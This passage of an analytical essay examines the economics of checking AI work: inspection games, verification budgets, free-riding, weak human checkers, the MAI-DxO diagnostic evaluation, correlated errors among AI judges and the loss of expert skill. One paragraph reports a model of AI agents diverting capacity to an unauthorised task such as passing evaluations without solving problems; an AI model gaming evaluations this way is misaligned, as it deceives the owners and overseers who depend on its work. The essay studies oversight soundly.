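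The game also applies to the sale of AI models. In *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (2026), the seller deceives the buyer about the model it delivers if the buyer never verifies. Where verification is cheap and effective enough, the only equilibrium is again mixed, with the seller sometimes deceiving and the buyer sometimes verifying.

### Good work that depends on being checked

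In the inspection game, the seller is careful only as long as it expects checks. If a buyer finds that 98 per cent of drafts are good, that figure measures how well the seller works under inspection and does not predict how well it would work without it. The buyer may wrongly conclude from the figure that the seller is reliable and the checks are unnecessary.

A buyer who could commit to checking would do much better. Without that commitment, each draft costs the buyer an average of $200 in equilibrium, in checks or losses. If the buyer instead announced that it would check 11 per cent of drafts at random, and the seller believed it, a careless seller would save $30 a draft but lose an expected $33. The seller would always be careful, and the buyer would pay $22 a draft. The promise would be hard to keep, because the checks would never find anything and in every budget round someone could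 object to paying lawyers who find no errors.

With AI, the seller usually serves thousands of customers with the same system, so one customer's checks barely affect how careful the seller is. Together, the customers' checks make the seller more careful, which benefits them all, but each customer can save money by leaving the checks to the others.

One objection is that AI companies have other reasons to do good work. They compete hard on tasks that are easy to score, such as programming and mathematics, and the same model often serves both programmers and lawyers. A developer that improves its model to win programmers may also improve the contracts it drafts, even if no lawyer checks them. Some sellers also have reasons to check the work themselves. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models firms that build services on AI models. These firms put more effort into verification when they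 care more about future business and when more of their clients have a lot to lose. In the paper's numerical example, a low-stakes client gains 1 from a correct answer and loses 1.5 from an invented one, while a high-stakes client gains 3 and loses 10. Once high-stakes clients make up about a quarter of the market, switching to a more expensive and more reliable underlying model becomes profitable for the firm.

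If such incentives are strong enough, quality need not collapse when buyers stop checking, and the 2 per cent in the example has little to do with how often a real system errs. But the prospect of future business encourages good work only if clients eventually find out about bad answers, and a developer that competes on scores has most reason to improve what the scores measure. A better general model may write better contracts, but the developer must also decide whether to pay for tests on contract law, and nobody publishes a ranking of systems by the number of disputes their contracts cause ten years later. Someone has to check the unscored work to find out how much skill carries over to it from scored work.

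### Two costs and four zones

Catalini and colleagues extend the comparison of cost and budget from one buyer to every task in an economy. In words, their two cost formulas are

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × recorded knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience.

Complexity here means roughly how many hard-to-measure things the right answer depends on. Waiting is a burden even if the expert needs only minutes to read the output, because the expert remains responsible until the outcome is known. A compiler, the software that translates code for a machine, reports an error within milliseconds, while a venture capital investment may take years to fail. Experience eases the burden of waiting because it often lets the expert foresee how a case will turn out.

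Firms automate a task when automation is cheaper than paying a person, and people can check the result when checking costs less than the budget for it. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones.

| Zone | AI cheaper than a person? | Check within budget? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | AI does the work and people check it |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | AI does the work and nobody checks it properly |
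| Human Artisan | No | Yes | People do the work, and others can check it |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | People do the work, and nobody can afford to check it |

As computing power grows, tasks move from the bottom half of the table to the top half. The cost of checking determines whether they end up in the Safe Industrial or the Runaway Risk zone. Corporate strategy, for example, is dangerous because an AI system can produce good quarterly figures and persuasive arguments long before anyone knows whether the strategy was right.

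The paper summarises the danger as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. This gap can mislead, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose AI is cheaper for 60 per cent of tasks and people can afford to check 50 per cent. The gap is 10 percentage points, but if only 30 per cent of tasks meet both conditions, then another 30 per cent are cheaper for AI to do but too expensive to check, which puts them in the Runaway Risk zone.

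Experts check work faster but charge more. Catalini and colleagues assume that wages rise more than proportionally with experience. Suppose a junior lawyer charges $100 an hour and takes two hours to check a contract, for a total of $200. A senior lawyer with twice the experience takes one hour. If the senior lawyer charges $283 an hour, the check costs $83 more, and a company with a budget of $250 can't afford it. At $150 an hour, the check would cost $50 less than the junior lawyer's. Whether experience makes checking cheaper therefore depends on how steeply pay rises with it, and the paper gives no figure for that.

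In this account, experts move to fields where failure is expensive for whoever deploys the AI, such as health care, finance and defence. Even there, they check only samples of the AI's work. Firms use AI without experts where harm is spread thinly across many people or the law is weak.

### What the model assumes

The paper estimates none of these quantities. It takes the average wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given, and only sketches most of its extensions. Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, an interview with Catalini, describes the work as an economic model, a scenario, a warning and a set of recommendations, and distinguishing these parts helps the reader.

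The formula for the cost of automating a task has computing power in the denominator, so if computing power grows without limit, that cost falls to zero and AI eventually becomes cheaper for every task. The formula for checking doesn't include computing power, so the widening gap follows from the assumption that checking stays limited by human time. If AI does the checking, the cost of checking collapses too, and the danger returns only with the added assumption of shared blind spots.

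Two of the assumptions also have opposite implications for the cost of checking. In the core model, wages are fixed and a loss of experience, for instance because AI has taken over junior work, makes checking more expensive. In the extension, pay rises more than proportionally with experience, so less experienced checkers cost less per check and the same loss should make checking cheaper. Letting wages rise as experts become scarce could reconcile the two, but the paper does not work this out.

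A third problem is that work can move into the map's Runaway Risk zone simply because the AI has improved. For the company with the contracts, the budget for a check was error rate × chance of detection × loss. If the error rate falls from 5 to 0.1 per cent, the budget falls from $500 to $10, and a $200 check becomes unaffordable, which puts contract drafting in the zone. The paper notes elsewhere that firms rationally check less when their AI systems are more reliable, but the zone's name does not distinguish work that is unchecked because it hardly needs checking from work that is unchecked because someone else will bear the loss.

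### Checks that benefit people who did not pay

If the error rate is again 5 per cent, a check prevents $500 of harm on average. But if the company bears only a tenth of the $10,000 loss, and the other party to the contract bears the rest, the check is worth only $50 to the company. The company will not pay $200 for it, although the check would leave society $300 better off. This is the simplest reason to expect too few checks, and it applies even when companies are rational and well informed.

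Catalini and colleagues add that checks help other firms too, by producing precedents, tools and knowledge about how systems fail. In their derivation, many firms each choose how much effort to put into checking. Each additional unit of effort costs a firm more than the last, and the total effort of all firms determines how much of the economy's AI output is reliably verified. A firm stops when

cost of the next unit = fraction of the harm the firm bears × total harm that the unit prevents.

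Suppose each hour of checking prevents $1,000 of harm across the economy. The first hour costs a firm $10, and each later hour costs $10 more than the one before. The hundredth hour costs $1,000, so 100 hours is best for society. A firm that bears a tenth of the harm saves only $100 per hour of checking, so it stops after 10 hours. A firm that bears none of the harm does no checking. The paper also predicts a problem if buyers cannot tell verified work from unverified work, because careful sellers then have higher costs but cannot charge higher prices.

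Full liability would solve only part of the problem. It can make a firm pay for all the harm that its own outputs cause, but it gives the firm no reason to care that its findings would also prevent harm at a competitor. A firm that wants to stay ahead may prefer to keep them secret. The formula combines these two kinds of benefit, so it suggests that full liability would be enough, since that raises the fraction to one. Securing the benefit to other firms calls for some way to share the cost of finding things out.

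A later model casts doubt on whether more checking is always better. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), by Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, describes firms whose AI agents split their computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the actual problem. The agents value both the firm's profit and their score on the unauthorised task. Prices limit how much capacity they divert, even if nobody checks. When agents everywhere divert capacity, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. Useful AI work then becomes more profitable, which makes diversion less attractive. This limit weakens if diversion raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms, because such a loss reduces profits but not the agents' scores. The economy can then settle into either low or high diversion.

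In Pinter's model, owners can pay for verification. People are not necessarily better off when all firms check more, because the extra checking raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable and undoes part of the gain. But people can benefit if all firms together move a little spending from AI capacity to verification. A single owner has too little reason to do this, because one firm's choice hardly changes the shared risk.

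This differs from the problem of the faulty contracts. Pinter's agents misbehave because of what they value, and prices can restrain them only because they also value profit. An honest error in a contract does not become rarer when wages fall. To estimate the size of the effects, Pinter asked AI models for plausible parameter values. These implied little diversion, but they are weak evidence about real firms. Still, the model shows that the case for more checking also depends on what firms would otherwise do with the money.

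### When others can learn the answer free

Grossman and Stiglitz made an older and more general version of the free-riding argument in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). They asked why anyone would pay for research on a financial asset if its price already reflected everything known about it. In their model, traders can pay to learn part of what the asset will return. Those who learn good news buy and push up the price, so other traders can infer the news without paying.

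If the price reveals the news perfectly, traders who paid for research do no better than the rest, so nobody pays. But if nobody pays, the price reveals nothing, and a trader could profit by paying for research. The market therefore has no equilibrium. Noise, in the form of random changes in the asset's supply, makes an equilibrium possible because it also moves the price. Other traders then cannot tell for certain whether a high price means good news, and those who paid keep enough of an advantage to cover their costs.

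More noise leads more traders to pay for research, but in the model their research exactly offsets the noise, so the price stays as informative as before. Cheaper research does make the price more informative.

Similarly, a worthwhile test of an AI system can go unbought. Suppose a hundred companies use the same contract-drafting system, and each would gain $50,000 from knowing whether the system's error rate is below 0.1 per cent. Together they would gain $5 million from a test that costs $600,000, but none would pay for it alone. Even if the result were worth $1 million to each, every company would prefer to wait for another to pay, especially if it could learn the result by watching which system that company then used.

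Secrecy has the same effect here as noise, because a company that can hide its test results has more reason to pay for them. But if all hundred companies pay, they spend $60 million to learn the same fact. If the parallel holds, making tests cheaper would do more good than making their results easier to hide.

The parallel has limits. Traders in the model gain at one another's expense, but a company that learns its contracts are unsafe gains even if everyone else learns it too. Grossman and Stiglitz say explicitly that they have not examined whether society benefits from the traders' research. Each trader is also too small to affect how much information the price conveys, whereas a large buyer of AI services may know that if it does not pay for a test, nobody will.

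Free riding is also a much smaller problem for some checks than for others. A company that has a lawyer read its own contract keeps most of the benefit, since hardly anyone else needs to know whether that contract is sound. But measuring how often the system gets contracts wrong helps every customer, because each needs the error rate to decide whether to hire the lawyer. The $600,000 test costs $600 a contract for a company with 1,000 contracts a year, three times the price of having each one checked, but only 60 cents a contract for an organisation that handles a million.

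## What a second check adds, from a person or from another AI

In most of the examples so far, the buyer had a checker who could recognise bad work. As AI systems improve, the available checker will often be less accurate than the system. Such a check can still be worth paying for, but only if the checker and the AI make mistakes on different cases and somebody can settle their disagreements. Both conditions also apply when the checker is a second AI system.

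### A checker who is less accurate than the AI

Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 95 per cent of the time. A person who answers the same questions without seeing the AI's answers is right 80 per cent of the time, and the two make independent errors. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.19 + 0.04 = 0.23.

They therefore disagree on 23 per cent of questions, and the AI is wrong in about 17 per cent of those disagreements (0.04 ÷ 0.23). If the AI is right 99.9 per cent of the time, they still disagree on about 20 per cent of questions, but the AI is wrong in only 0.4 per cent of the disagreements.

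| Per 10,000 questions | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 500 | 10 |
| AI and person disagree | 2,300 | 2,006 |
| AI wrong and person right | 400 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 2 |

A buyer who has only the two answers should side with the AI every time, so the person's opinion never changes the decision. It becomes useful when someone more reliable reviews the disagreements. Suppose the person charges $20 a question and a specialist who is always right charges $200. With the 95 per cent system, having the person check every answer and the specialist review only the disagreements costs $1,650 for each error found, compared with $4,000 if the specialist read everything. However, the cheaper method misses a fifth of the errors.

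With the 99.9 per cent system, the same arrangement costs about $75,000 for each error found. If an error costs the buyer $10,000, as in the contract example, the check is well worth paying for with the first system but not with the second. Checking the second system may still make sense where an error can kill someone.

All these figures assume that the person's errors are independent of the AI's. If the person tends to get the same questions wrong, the disagreements contain fewer of the AI's mistakes, and each one costs more to find.

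### Measuring a system that outperforms its examiners

Some buyers and regulators need only the AI's error rate, without having every mistake corrected. That turns out to be just as hard with a weak checker. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a system errs on 0.1 or 0.5 per cent of questions, and can only compare its answers with those of a checker known to be right 80 per cent of the time. With independent errors,

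rate of disagreement = 20% + 0.6 × the AI's error rate.

The regulator should see 20.06 per cent disagreement in one scenario and 20.30 per cent in the other. It needs roughly 220,000 cases to tell these apart with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level. With a checker who is never wrong, it would need about a thousand.

The regulator must also know the checker's accuracy almost exactly. If the checker is right 79.76 per cent of the time instead of 80, the rate of disagreement rises as much as it would if the AI made five times as many errors. Measuring the checker's accuracy to within a quarter of a percentage point takes more than 100,000 questions with known answers, and a regulator who had those could test the AI on them directly.

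One way around the problem is to use a panel. If nine people are each right 80 per cent of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 98 per cent of the time, and the regulator needs about 11,000 cases. With nine answers per case, that is still about 100,000 answers. People's errors are also not independent. If everybody gets the same tenth of the questions wrong, a panel of any size gets at least 10 per cent wrong.

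Another way to check the AI is to wait for the outcome. A biopsy, a later scan or a court ruling can settle questions that opinions cannot. But the result may arrive after the developer has replaced the system, and often only some cases have one. A patient whom the AI sends home does not have a biopsy, so a missed tumour is found only if the patient returns.

A checker needs far fewer cases when the test questions are harder. If a good system errs on 5 per cent of difficult questions and a worse one on 25 per cent, a checker who is right 80 per cent of the time can tell them apart in about 100 cases. But the checker will probably find those questions difficult too, and the result does not show how often either system errs on ordinary questions.

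Even a written answer key can contain errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested AI models on rough numerical estimates, and an audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the answers in the key as possibly wrong. If that share of a yes-or-no key were wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would score 94.5 per cent, and a system that had learned the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key would score higher. Among high scores, a better one may therefore mean only closer agreement with the key.

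### Where Microsoft's correct answers came from

In October 2026 the journal Science published a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that diagnoses patients step by step. Most medical AI models take in all the symptoms and test results at once (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026), whereas MAI-DxO decides what to ask, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the results come in. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians with reference materials. Physicians without references scored 22 per cent (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

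These physicians would make poor judges of the system if they could offer only their own diagnoses. If their errors were independent of MAI-DxO's, a physician who is right 36 per cent of the time would be right in only about one in ten disagreements with it. The 83 per cent figure must therefore be based on something more reliable than the physicians' opinions.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the research, describes how the researchers built the test from 304 consecutive cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. The cases came from clinicopathological conferences, where doctors work through a difficult case and compare their reasoning with the final diagnosis. The researchers used that diagnosis as the ground truth. This in effect combined a harder test with waiting for the outcome,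 and other doctors had already done the expensive work of establishing the diagnoses.

AI systems ran most of the evaluation. One model, the Gatekeeper, held the full case file and disclosed a finding only when the physician or AI system under test asked for it. It made up realistic results for tests that the published case did not mention, because answering "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant. Another model, the Judge, compared each proposed diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counted as correct, meaning that the proposed diagnosis would have led to largely the same treatment as the published one.

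The Judge ran on o3, an OpenAI model that also powered the most accurate version of MAI-DxO. It was given the published diagnosis and only had to decide whether another diagnosis matched it. Physicians independently graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the Judge on five, including four where they thought it had been too strict. With a good answer key, an AI can apparently mark another AI's work well even when both run on the same model, which might be expected to make it overlook mistakes.

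However, the key includes no patients who were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds a disease that is not there. A system that suspected something rare in everybody might do well on the cases in the key and then send healthy people for biopsies. In the credence-goods market, patients were least likely to notice this error.

The comparison with physicians also favours the system. In the 2025 account, the 21 physicians, 17 of them in primary care, worked alone and without references. They averaged 20 per cent accuracy, and the best reached 41 per cent. In practice they would have sent many of these patients to a specialist, and as EconoTimes notes, Microsoft did not compare the system with specialist teams. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a separate study of emergency cases in which the gap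 was much smaller. An OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67 per cent of cases, and physicians in 55 per cent.

Memorised answers are a less convincing explanation for MAI-DxO's lead. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest cases until they had settled their methods. The journal had published most of these cases after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older ones.

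Microsoft now plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. The correct diagnoses won't be known in advance, as they are for cases published in a journal. When the system and the physician disagree, the researchers will need specialists, further tests or time to find out which was right.

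### Reviewing an answer instead of producing one

The physicians in Microsoft's study solved the cases themselves and did not review MAI-DxO's answers, so their scores do not show how many of its errors they would have caught. Checking a diagnosis can be much easier than thinking of it. Nori and colleagues describe a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. MAI-DxO asked about it, the patient admitted it, and a laboratory test supported the diagnosis. A doctor who would never have thought of hand sanitiser could still have understood the test result. That checking can be easier is probably the best argument for keeping a human checker who is less accurate than the AI.

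A reviewer who can overrule the AI may also replace right answers with wrong ones. What matters is both the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects and the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils:

final error rate = AI errors the reviewer misses + right answers the reviewer spoils.

Suppose the AI errs in 5 per cent of cases and the reviewer corrects 60 per cent of those errors. That removes 3 errors per 100 cases, so the review reduces errors overall only if the reviewer changes fewer than about 3 per cent of the right answers to wrong ones. If the AI errs in 0.1 per cent of cases, the limit drops to 0.06 per cent, or 6 right answers in 10,000. Few people overrule right answers that rarely. The benefit of laws that give a human the final decision over an AI system therefore depends on how often reviewers correct wrong answers and how often they overrule right ones.

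To measure the rates, researchers must know which answers are wrong, for instance because they planted the errors themselves. The people who built the MAI-DxO test instead asked physicians to search 508 of the Gatekeeper's responses for hints and other lapses. The physicians flagged eight and, after discussing them, concluded that none had given away a diagnosis. That is reassuring only if the physicians would have noticed a hint, and because nobody had planted any, the researchers could not tell how many the physicians would have missed.

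Reviews of real work have the same weakness. Deloitte's reviewers had caught little, but this became clear only when Rudge and the newspaper found what they had missed. A high catch rate in a trial also might not last, because inspectors tend to overlook rare errors and reviewers who rely on AI may lose some of their skill.

### When the checker is another AI

A second AI system can read every contract for a tiny fraction of a lawyer's fee, without the lapses that boredom causes in people. Suppose the drafting system makes a serious error in 5 per cent of contracts and the second system has a 90 per cent chance of catching any given error. If somebody corrects every error it catches, the error rate falls to 0.5 per cent.

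Now suppose that half of the errors are blind spots that the two systems share. For example, both may have learned the same outdated rule. The checker catches none of these and 90 per cent of the others:

2.5% + 0.1 × 2.5% = 2.75%.

Adding a third system with the same blind spots brings the rate down to about 2.5 per cent, and further systems barely help.

Even so, the company should buy the AI check. At $10,000 an error, it prevents an average loss of $225 a draft and may cost a few cents. The harm comes if the company then wrongly drops the lawyer's check. If it believes that only 0.5 per cent of contracts are still faulty, it will expect a lawyer who catches every error to save it $50 a draft, and it will not pay $200 for that. In fact 2.75 per cent are still faulty, so the lawyer would save it $275 a draft, which is more than the $200 fee.

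Testing may not show the company that the checker catches only 45 per cent of the errors the drafting system really makes. If the company's engineers plant ordinary drafting errors, the checker will catch 90 per cent of them, as advertised.

Catalini and colleagues base their warning about AI checkers on shared blind spots, but they assume their model's penalty for correlated errors rather than estimate it. How much the penalty matters depends on how many errors AI systems share, which other researchers have measured.

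The person who was right 80 per cent of the time disagreed with the AI on four fifths of its errors, so 1 per cent of answers remained wrong after a specialist settled the disagreements. On a rough comparison, the AI checker does better only if it shares fewer than about one in nine of the first system's errors. However, the person raises many more false alarms and costs far more. The person's errors may not be independent of the AI's either, because AI systems learned much of their information from texts that people wrote, including the mistakes in them.

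### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of language models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models, they matched 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance.

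Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the effect was small, at 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that also accounts for each model's confidence in its answers. If the trend continues, AI checkers will become less independent as they become more accurate.

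A buyer cannot always tell from the brand whether two models are alike. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

Shared errors distort the marks that one AI gives another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, it overrated nearly all the less accurate models, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models, because it rejected correct answers that differed from its own. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without a key. All nine favoured models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. For example, a large model from the Qwen family judged a small Qwen model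 to be right 71 per cent of the time and a larger Llama model 67 per cent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had been right 41 per cent of the time and the Llama model 51 per cent.

Correlation also limits what a panel of AI systems can add. A standard formula converts a panel into an equivalent number of independent votes:

independent votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation).

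*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *Hidden Clones* (2026) used a different method on 17 models that answer questions about images and found them worth fewer than three independent votes.

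*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but a person without legal knowledge could not have told which one to believe.

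### What the correlations may exaggerate

Some of this agreement probably has innocent causes. Good multiple-choice questions include a tempting wrong option, and people fall for it too. The answer key can also be wrong, in which case every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same error. Such mistakes make up a larger share of a better model's apparent errors, which could partly explain the finding that accurate models err alike.

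The study of numerical estimates tested whether mistakes in the answer key explain the models' shared errors. Across 15 small models, errors on the same question correlated at 0.64 to 0.83, depending on how the researchers treated extreme values. Removing the 5.5 per cent of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average error per question by only about 5 per cent. The answer key was therefore not the main cause in that test, although it could matter more for stronger models, which make fewer errors of their own.

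Few of these studies compare AI systems with people, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) does so for forecasts. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlated at 0.77 on average, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, nine people whose errors correlate at 0.2 count as 3.5 independent votes, compared with 1.3 for nine AI systems whose errors correlate at 0.77. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier research on other questions, and because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

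Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 in the forecasting study, but *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between them over 62 tasks. It found an average of 0.90 among a group of other leading models. The drift study measured how far responses deviated from a standard, not whether they were right, and Claude and Gemini deviated least, which may have left little variation to correlate. Still, the result suggests that two systems can be independent on one kind of work and nearly interchangeable on another, so a buyer would need figures for the work in question.

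The choice between a human and an AI checker depends most on how often human experts make the same errors as the AI system. Correlations between AI systems' errors don't measure this. If lawyers choose the same tempting wrong answers as the models, replacing the lawyers with a second model loses less independence than it seems to.

### Finding a checker that errs differently

Buying the checker from a different developer may make its results only somewhat more independent of the first model's. In *Hidden Clones*, the models' results correlated at 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. The study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between families.

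Lower correlation may also do less good than expected. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two readers both accept a false claim. If one accepts a share *p* of false claims and the other a share *q*, then

share both accept = *p* × *q* + correlation × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)).

If one reader accepts 10 per cent of false claims and another accepts 5 per cent, both accept 0.5 per cent when their errors are independent. If the better reader errs only on claims that the other also gets wrong, both accept 5 per cent. The share is 2.9 per cent when the correlation between their errors is 0.36, and 2.2 per cent when it is 0.26. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but the better reader's error rate is halved, the share falls to 1.9 per cent, so a buyer can gain more from a more accurate checker than from one whose errors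 are less correlated with the first reader's.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same when they tested 15 models that anyone can download. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family.

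Reading the models' internal activity also caught more errors than reading their written answers, and lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3 to 9.1 per cent. But the improvement came from greater accuracy, and the models' errors stayed at least as correlated as before.

The same researchers propose a test that needs no answer key. They give two models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. Suppose that in 100 pairs, both models accept the false claim 10 times, and in 6 of those they both also accept the true claim. The contradictions show a shared error rate of at least 6 per cent. In the other 4 pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so the test can't distinguish their answers from correct ones.

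This makes the test cheap to run, but a developer can train a model to pass it by avoiding contradictions, without making the model's answers correct. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find shared errors among claims that both models accept. Given one shared error and one correct agreement, it ranked the error as more suspicious 82 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of data but only about 65 per cent on new kinds, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Training the detector required claims with known answers, so this method still needed an answer key.

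Formal proof is a much more independent check. A proof checker applies fixed rules and did not learn from the texts that misled the AI, so nothing would lead it to repeat the AI's mistakes. The weak point is still translating what people want into a formal statement. If an AI system does the translating, two attempts may contain the same misunderstanding. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tried to prevent this by having AI models write each specification, a precise statement of what a program should do, in two different formal languages. Among pairs of wrong specifications, the share with the same wrong meaning fell from 25.2 to 21.9 per cent on one set of programming tasks and from 10.1 to 5.7 per cent on another. Using two languages helped, but many of the misunderstandings had evidently arisen before the models started writing.

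A checker can also gather evidence that the first system did not have. Software that looks up a citation in a library catalogue is not prone to the same errors as the model that invented it, and a system that reads the current statute need not rely on what it learned about Colombian law in training. This may be the most practical way to make AI checks more independent, as long as the catalogue or statute book does not fill up with unchecked AI output.

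MAI-DxO gives some idea of how far a single model can correct itself when it can get new evidence. The model plays five doctors, one of whom argues against the favoured diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. With o3, this raised accuracy from 78.6 to 81.9 per cent, though the gain may have been due to chance. Running several such panels and having another panel choose the best diagnosis raised accuracy to 85.5 per cent. That removed about a third of the errors o3 made alone, far less than the 90 per cent in the contract example. The remaining errors could be counted only because the journal had printed the correct diagnoses.

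## Where the next checkers would come from

Doctors could establish the diagnoses used as MAI-DxO's answer key because they had spent years treating patients. Much of what they know is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down. People who stop practising tend to lose it, and each generation has to learn it again. If AI takes over the work that beginners learn from, fewer people may be able to check AI, without anyone intending it.

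The shortage would take a long time to appear. Suppose 1,000 people enter a profession every year, everyone works for 40 years, and only those with at least ten years' experience can check an AI system's work. The profession then has 30,000 checkers. If entry falls by 16 per cent and stays there, the number of checkers does not change for ten years. It then falls to 28,400 after 20 years and 25,200 after 40. If employers noticed the shortage and hired more beginners, the first of them would not qualify as checkers for another ten years.

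### Skill that practice builds

Catalini and colleagues treat expertise as a stock that grows with learning and shrinks with time. In words, their equation is

change in skill = learning rate × study^γ × practice^(1 − γ) − decay rate × skill.

Study means formal education. Practice means time spent on the job's routine work, plus time in simulations, which counts for less if the simulation is unrealistic. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much theory matters. It is high in theoretical physics and low in entrepreneurship.

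Because the equation multiplies study by practice, more of one cannot fully make up for losing the other. Suppose γ is 0.25 and a trainee lawyer spends 10 hours a week studying and 30 hours on routine work. With a learning rate of 1, the trainee gains 22.8 units of skill a week before decay. Then AI takes over 20 hours of the routine work.

| What the trainee does with the 20 hours | Skill gained per week |
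|---|---|
| Routine work, as before | 22.8 |
| Nothing that teaches | 10.0 |
| More study | 13.2 |
| Simulations half as instructive as real work | 16.8 |
| Simulations as instructive as real work | 22.8 |

A trainee who never practises gains no skill, however much they study. A trainee who gains skill more slowly cannot catch up by taking longer, because skill levels off once the weekly gain only replaces what decays. Someone who gains 10 units a week instead of 22.8 ends up with 44 per cent of the skill.

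Juniors learn from routine work partly because they do it near experts. They see which facts an expert looks at and which they ignore, and Catalini and colleagues argue that people who never see this cannot properly judge an AI's output. But a firm saves money by replacing a junior as soon as AI costs less than the junior's wage, and much of the loss falls on whoever would have employed that junior ten years later. Catalini and colleagues call the result the "Missing Junior Loop".

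The paper assumes this equation rather than estimating it from data. The equation doesn't count time spent checking AI as practice, which is an important omission. Radiologists who review AI readings all day probably learn something, especially if they later find out the patients' outcomes. If reviewing teaches nearly as much as doing, the loss could be small. Some professionals will also keep doing the work themselves, as more skilled sellers did in the credence-goods experiment with the rentable algorithm.

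### Experts who train their own replacements

Automation can also reduce demand for existing experts. When a lawyer corrects an AI-drafted contract, the firm can store the correction and use it to train the next version. That version handles similar contracts correctly, so the firm needs the lawyer for fewer of them. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". In their model, the knowledge available to machines grows through ordinary research and also in proportion to the hours experts spend checking.

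Experts might be better off if they all refused to help train AI systems, but none gains by refusing alone. Suppose an AI developer needs corrections that any one of ten specialists could supply. It offers $100,000 to one specialist who will provide them, and once the system is trained, each of the ten loses $50,000 of future work. As a group, they gain $100,000 and lose $500,000. But a specialist who turns the offer down still loses $50,000 if a colleague accepts, so each does better to take the money.

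The paper explains why experts may lose work, but they can lose work and still be able to check. A lawyer who has taught a system to spot a bad clause can still spot one, and forgets how only after years without practice. Checking may become less effective sooner, for a reason the paper does not discuss. A system that learns from its checkers' corrections also learns their mistakes, so it becomes more likely to err on the same cases they do.

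The model also leaves out the possibility that knowledge transferred to machines goes out of date, as it can when tax rules change or new diseases appear. Experts might stay in demand to correct AI systems if unfamiliar cases appeared faster than the systems learned to handle them.

### Learning from the best experts

A profession can lose skill even if every beginner still finds a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which people spend the first half of their careers as novices and the second half as experts. Each expert runs a project with a fixed number of routine tasks. Machines do some of them and novices do the rest. In the 2026 revision, novices acquire the skill of the expert they work for and later pass it on to their own novices.

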